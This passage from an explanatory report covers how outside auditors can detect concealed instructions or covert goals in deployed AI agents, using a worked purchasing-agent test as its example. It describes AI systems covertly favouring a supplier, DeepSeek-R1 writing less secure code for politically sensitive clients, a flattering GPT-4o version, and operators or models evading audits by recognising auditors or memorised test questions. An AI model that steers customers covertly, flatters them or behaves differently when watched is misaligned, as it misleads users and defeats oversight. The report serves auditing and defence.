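Some of the definitions cover things ordinary assistants also do. Deliberate vagueness includes phrases such as "it depends", and political manipulation includes refusing to discuss sensitive subjects. A judge may therefore treat the same habits as manipulation or as normal, depending on its instructions. When GPT-4.1 received all ten definitions, it flagged 88% of the innocent answers in the political set, up from 25% with the general instruction. GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the innocent answers in the computer-code set, up from 12%. Without definitions, GPT-4.1 missed 96%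 of the deliberately vague answers, presumably because a cautious answer looks normal.

The researchers also looked for hidden intentions in public models that nobody had set up to misbehave, and found examples of all ten kinds. In one, a user who wanted to recommend a cheap, sturdy car asked whether to suggest Chevrolet or Dongfeng. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which the researchers classed as commercial manipulation, though a model that small could just as well have garbled the word "cheap". Their category includes accidental as well as deliberate influence, so even a correct flag does not establish that anyone concealed an instruction.

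Sometimes the judge is right to flag an answer that is counted as a false alarm. Reviewers for *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided a planted error, and found a different, real error in 22 of them. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that some of their judges' false positives may also be valid detections of another hidden intention.

People also disagree about manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated manipulation in 17 conversations on a five-point scale and gave the same rating to only 6. The annotators for *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option, but less closely on whether it exploited the customer's situation.

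Judges make fewer false alarms when the question is narrow. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) asked judges whether answers were aligned with the state. Measured against human ratings, Claude Opus gave 3 false positives in 200 trials and GPT-5.5 gave 1, although both missed more of the real cases. At 1% prevalence, a judge that caught half the real cases and had a 0.5% false-positive rate would be right in about half its flags. But the auditor has to know the topic beforehand, and a state-aligned answer may come from the model's training data without an instruction from its operator.

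The law does not provide the missing standard. The European Union has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the prohibition does not require an intent to deceive, but it generally does not cover uses that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also permit "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that it includes an explanation of the system's objectives and how the system works. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding.

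A judge that reads only one answer cannot apply these tests, because they depend on what the operator has disclosed elsewhere and what happened to the customer afterwards. The outdoor shop's instruction to recommend Acme first among equally suitable products would probably fall outside the prohibition, since a customer who buys one suitable tent instead of another suffers little harm. It would still be a concealed instruction if the shop did not disclose it. The same recommendation could come from a shop assistant with no such instruction, or from one whose operator discloses that it favours Acme.

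*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* suggests that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then check whether the shop had declared its preference for Acme and ask the judge only about steering that the declared goals do not explain.

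## What an outside auditor can establish about someone else's agent

An auditor who examines another company's agent usually has no more access than a customer. To compare outputs, the auditor needs a clean copy of the agent's model, a service that stays the same, and many fresh answers. The operator may provide none of these.

### Auditing as a customer

An auditor can compare the agent with a clean copy of its underlying model if that model is open, or with the developer's own service if the model is closed but anyone can rent it. Wang and colleagues tried the second approach with nine OpenAI models. Their tool-choice test distinguished all 36 pairs of models and detected no difference between the models served directly by OpenAI and the same models on the reseller OpenRouter. Each test takes 1,000 queries, which usually cost less than a dollar. But some developers offer a model only inside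 their own agent. The auditor then has no reference and can only compare the agent with itself, by changing one detail of a request or watching for changes over time.

Prompts and models can also change during the audit. If the auditor alternates between the agent and the reference, both samples at least cover the same days. An operator that serves different versions to different customers at once is harder to audit. Wang and colleagues simulated a provider that answers some requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. When they substituted GPT-4o-mini for GPT-4o, their test detected the substitution until the real GPT-4o handled half of the requests. A concealed instruction that is active in only half of an agent's conversations would halve the difference the auditor is trying to measure, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many answers.

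Personalisation can lead an agent to answer two customers differently without any concealed instruction. An agent that remembers three earlier orders from Acme may suggest Acme again because the customer seemed satisfied. An auditor can rule out the effect of past orders by using only new accounts, but could then miss an instruction that applies to certain people. Srivastav and colleagues cite research in which a model treated most users properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable.

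Many agents return actions and very little text. According to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues, 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show the model's tool calls but hide its reasoning. Methods that score wording, such as Amram's, have almost nothing to score when an agent returns so little text. A single unexplained choice among a few suppliers also provides little evidence, so the auditor needs to observe many such choices.

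Running a thousand queries is easy on a rented model, but would take 50 days on an agent limited to 20 requests a day. The operator's terms of service may also forbid automated testing, and Wang and colleagues say auditors should respect such terms. An auditor could instead ask real customers to send a few requests each and share every answer. This sample would include the dull answers that are missing from the transcripts people post online.

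Customers' accounts also help against an operator that recognises the auditor and behaves well only during the audit. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger model's tool choices on 48 test questions. It passed on those questions but failed on 12 unseen ones, so they recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them often. Private questions work against an operator that has prepared for the test, but not against one that recognises the auditor's account or payment card and gives that customer a prompt without the concealed instructions.

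### Influences that outsiders have found

The security company CrowdStrike found a hidden influence in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by giving it programming tasks unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 tasks in areas such as databases and web development. The system prompt told the model whom it was writing code for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. CrowdStrike tried 121 such descriptions, including an empty one, and sent each combination of task and description five times, which gave 30,250 replies per model. Another language model rated how secure the code was. On 85 replies that a human also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

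R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Its code for Uyghurs and for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, was also significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each description received 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 replies. If the 19% also comes from 250 replies, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, three or four such differences would then be expected even if the model ignored the client, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though, because the affected groups are ones that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. The refusals are stronger evidence, because R1 refused to write code for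 Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it.

In this case the cause lies in the weights. CrowdStrike ran the model itself and wrote the system prompt, so no instruction from DeepSeek's app could interfere. When the model refused a request, it had often first worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning. A customer who got the same refusal from DeepSeek's app could not have told whether it came from the weights, a system prompt or a separate filter.

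However, a cause in the weights does not prove that there is a covert goal. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code, but says it lacks the information to be sure. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records an earlier CrowdStrike experiment with similar results.

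Srivastav and colleagues mention two cases with different causes. In the first, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users to the point of endorsing plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. Srivastav and colleagues present this as an unintended side effect of training on people's ratings, so the influence was in the weights. In the second, according to a 2023 report, some mental health apps had prompts instructing them to promote drug sales, and users did not know that this was advertising.

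In the 2026 experiments with sponsored flights, the researchers wrote the sponsor's instructions themselves, so the experiments are not further cases of this kind. The results show that many models would follow such a prompt, but not that any company has deployed one.

### Testing a purchasing agent

Suppose a company sells a purchasing agent to offices, and a customer suspects that it favours the supplier Acme. The agent reads quotes that the customer pastes in and chooses one. An auditor could test it like this:

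1. Write 200 purchasing tasks, such as ordering printer paper for Friday, each with two offers of about equal value.
2. Make two versions of each task. In one, Acme makes the first offer and its rival Birch makes the second. In the other, swap the names and change nothing else.
3. Send the 400 requests in random order, each in a fresh session without memory, and stop before payment.
4. On the same days, send the same requests to the agent's base model under each of ten harmless purchasing prompts.
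5. Fix the suspected supplier, the number of requests and the threshold before looking at any results.

Acme makes every offer exactly once, so an agent that ignores names will choose Acme half the time on average, even if it weighs price heavily or always prefers the first offer on the page. With 400 choices from the agent and 400 from a reference, the auditor has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in how often the two choose Acme.

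Suppose the agent chooses Acme in both versions of 98 tasks and Birch in both versions of 18. In the other 84, it chooses the same offer whichever supplier makes it. The agent therefore chooses Acme in 280 of 400 choices, or 70%. If names had no effect, the 116 tasks in which the agent stuck with one supplier should split about evenly between Acme and Birch, and a split as uneven as 98 to 18 would occur by chance less than once in a billion audits.

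The auditor now knows that the supplier's name matters, but the operator may not be the cause. A model can learn from its training data that Acme is well known or reliable. The reference shows how much of the preference exists without the operator's influence.

| Share of choices that go to Acme | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Agent 50%, every reference prompt about 50% | For requests like these, the operator adds a preference of at most about 7 points |
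| Agent 70%, no reference available | The supplier's name influences the agent, for an unknown reason |
| Agent 70%, reference prompts up to 68% | The base model's own preference can explain nearly all of the result |
| Agent 70%, reference prompts up to 55% | Something in the operator's service favours Acme over Birch |
| Agent 50% in the first half of the audit and 70% in the second, references steady at 50% | Something in the operator's service changed during the audit |

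The result in the top row does not rule out an instruction triggered by something absent from the test orders, such as a price above £10,000.

A gap of 15 points over every reference prompt is strong evidence of an influence, but it doesn't establish that the influence is a concealed instruction. The operator may have fine-tuned the model, or written ordinary software that moves Acme up the list before the model sees it. The operator may have disclosed the preference in its terms of service. The prompt may contain a reasonable rule, such as a preference for long-established suppliers, that happens to favor Acme.

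Testing more pairs of suppliers can eliminate some of these candidates. "Prefer Acme" and "avoid Birch" predict the same results in the first 400 requests. To distinguish them, the auditor can pair each supplier with a third one, Cedar. If the agent favours Acme over Cedar and treats Birch and Cedar alike, it prefers Acme. If it treats Acme and Cedar alike and favours Cedar over Birch, it avoids Birch.

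The auditor can also raise Acme's price in small steps. An instruction that applies only between equally good offers should stop affecting the agent's choices once Acme costs noticeably more, while a general order to favour Acme should still affect them after a few increases. The auditor could then describe the preference quite precisely, but would still not know the wording of any instruction.

An auditor who suspects favouritism but has no particular supplier in mind has to test every supplier. With 20 suppliers and a correction for 20 tests, each test needs nearly twice as many requests as the test of Acme does here.

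If the agent buys only from its operator's catalogue, the auditor can't swap the names. The auditor can instead ask the agent for the cheapest product that meets a written specification and check the purchase against the suppliers' published prices. This can show that the agent is failing its customers but not why, as with the sponsored umbrella.

### Disclosure by contract or law

A published system prompt would remove much of this uncertainty, even if the auditor doesn't trust the operator. The auditor could run the base model with the published prompt and compare its outputs with the deployed agent's. This would avoid many of the false alarms that make text comparisons against a bare model unreliable, because the reference would include the operator's routine instructions. If the outputs differ, the operator is using another prompt or model, or the auditor has failed to reproduce the agent's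 tools or some other detail. If they match, the published prompt probably accounts for the agent's usual behaviour, although the operator could have left out an instruction that is rarely triggered.

Buyers can demand the prompt in a contract. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the memorandum, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

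But the memorandum does not require vendors to hand over system prompts. Agencies must request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may request system prompts as part of "enhanced" transparency if they decide their planned use calls for more information. The same optional list includes any prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to someone else's model. This matters for agents because the company that sells one often did not train the model inside it.

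An agency that does ask has power over the vendor. Under the memorandum, agencies are to make the transparency requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its procurement staff in May 2026.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second criticism is too strong, since agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than when they extend them. But the rules do not apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. They are also mainly about ideology, so a vendor could argue that the rules don't cover a preference for Acme. Any disclosure goes to the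 agency rather than the public.

That last gap matters most when the agent may be secretly serving the government itself. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that federal agencies have good reason to look for models loyal to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for models loyal to the administration. The administration buys from the developers and controls their export licences, so a developer might build in a preference for it without being asked. The article proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. It adds that developers would benefit, because they could truthfully tell an official that nobody could insert a secret loyalty undetected. That would be true only if the evaluator had access to far more than the model's outputs. In Lamerton and Roger's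 black-box audits, the auditor never found the model's loyalty until it knew the politician's name.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems, but this ban does not require anyone to publish prompts. Someone has to detect the manipulation before the ban can be enforced. Srivastav and colleagues conclude from their judges' error rates that such bans will remain difficult to enforce without better auditing methods. The Act puts heavier duties on high-risk uses, but an agent that orders printer paper is unlikely to be one of them.

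### Proof of which prompt ran

An auditor who has read a prompt still needs to know that the agent uses it, and secure hardware offers one way to check. Some processors can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the files they have loaded, and sign it with a key built into the chip. If those files include the system prompt, the auditor can compute a hash from the disclosed text and compare it with the signed one. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and the signature covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If another server run by the operator later adds "recommend Acme" to each request, the hash stays the same, so the check misses the addition unless the signed software also records or blocks it.

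Cryptography can prove which model produced a reply without relying on trusted chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which uses a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. A provider commits to a model, then proves that this model produced a given reply. Anthropic wants to protect users from a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, and it calls trying to detect this from the output alone "unreliable".

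An operator could in principle use the same kind of proof to commit to a system prompt. An inspector could read the prompt once, in confidence, and outsiders could then check that the agent produced each reply using the prompt the inspector had approved.

The main obstacle is the extra computing needed to prove each reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the computing needed to run the model. At that rate, ten seconds of computing becomes about 12 to 16 minutes. An operator could instead prove a random sample of replies, which auditors would pick after the agent had sent them. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7–9.5% to the total computing. An operator that used a different prompt in 1% of replies would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 300 checks.

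Neither kind of proof would help against a covert goal. It would only confirm that the operator used the same compromised weights every time.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Finding a goal in the weights may require access to information about how a company trained them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it is doing this because it can't publish everything that bears on safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

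Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know they are taking those conclusions partly on trust. By contrast, an auditor who tests a purchasing agent from outside can publish all 400 requests and answers, and anyone can repeat the test.

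OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. The team will look at training, evaluations and the company's own use of the models. It has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

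Critics say the pilot gives outside researchers less access than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered them access equal to an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because it is voluntary and the four assessors are credible. No common standard exists to settle such disputes, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet agreed what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

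Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model may cause harm inside the company developing it long before then, many risks depend on that company's procedures as well as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. These are good reasons to put evaluators inside developers, but they have little to do with the purchasing agent, whose seller may rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and write the system prompt itself. An evaluator studying how the developer trained the model would have no particular reason to look at the seller's prompt.

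### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't infer an agent's concealed instructions from its ordinary outputs, mainly because an AI system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the untested ones. Auditors also can't study the parts of a black box separately. For example, a refusal in DeepSeek's app could come from the model or from a filter. Developers who know the tests can fix the behaviour on those tests and leave the underlying problem alone. Asking the model for an explanation isn't reliable either, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

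Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can use outputs alone to collect many conversations in which it doesn't, but access to the internals lets them check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier can read from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, even in conversations that nobody tested.

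Developers worry that such access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted interface, or on the company's premises as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and it is hard to defend as a general claim. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals and training data.

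Casper and colleagues concede that black-box tests can establish that a problem exists. A customer who wants to stop using a biased purchasing agent, or a regulator who wants to open an investigation, doesn't need a guarantee about every possible input. They need evidence that the agent treats suppliers unequally in the requests that customers actually send. An output-only audit tests the whole deployed service, including the prompt, the tools and any software around the model. Access to the weights alone would not reveal the operator's prompt. To read it, the auditor would need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

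A finite sample can support a limited guarantee. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests and find no misconduct, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident that misconduct occurs in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests. This assumes that they would recognise misconduct and that the operator cannot tell which requests they will check. Even then, they could miss misconduct that depends on a rare trigger.

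Casper and colleagues are therefore right that an outsider can't clear an agent or find the cause of its behaviour, but an outsider can still build a strong enough case to justify demanding the prompt. If the purchasing agent's operator hands over a prompt, the auditor can run the base model under it and repeat the 400 requests. If the model chooses Acme about 70% of the time, the prompt is enough to explain the gap. If it chooses Acme only 55% of the time, the prompt doesn't account for the agent's behaviour, and the operator still has to explain the difference.
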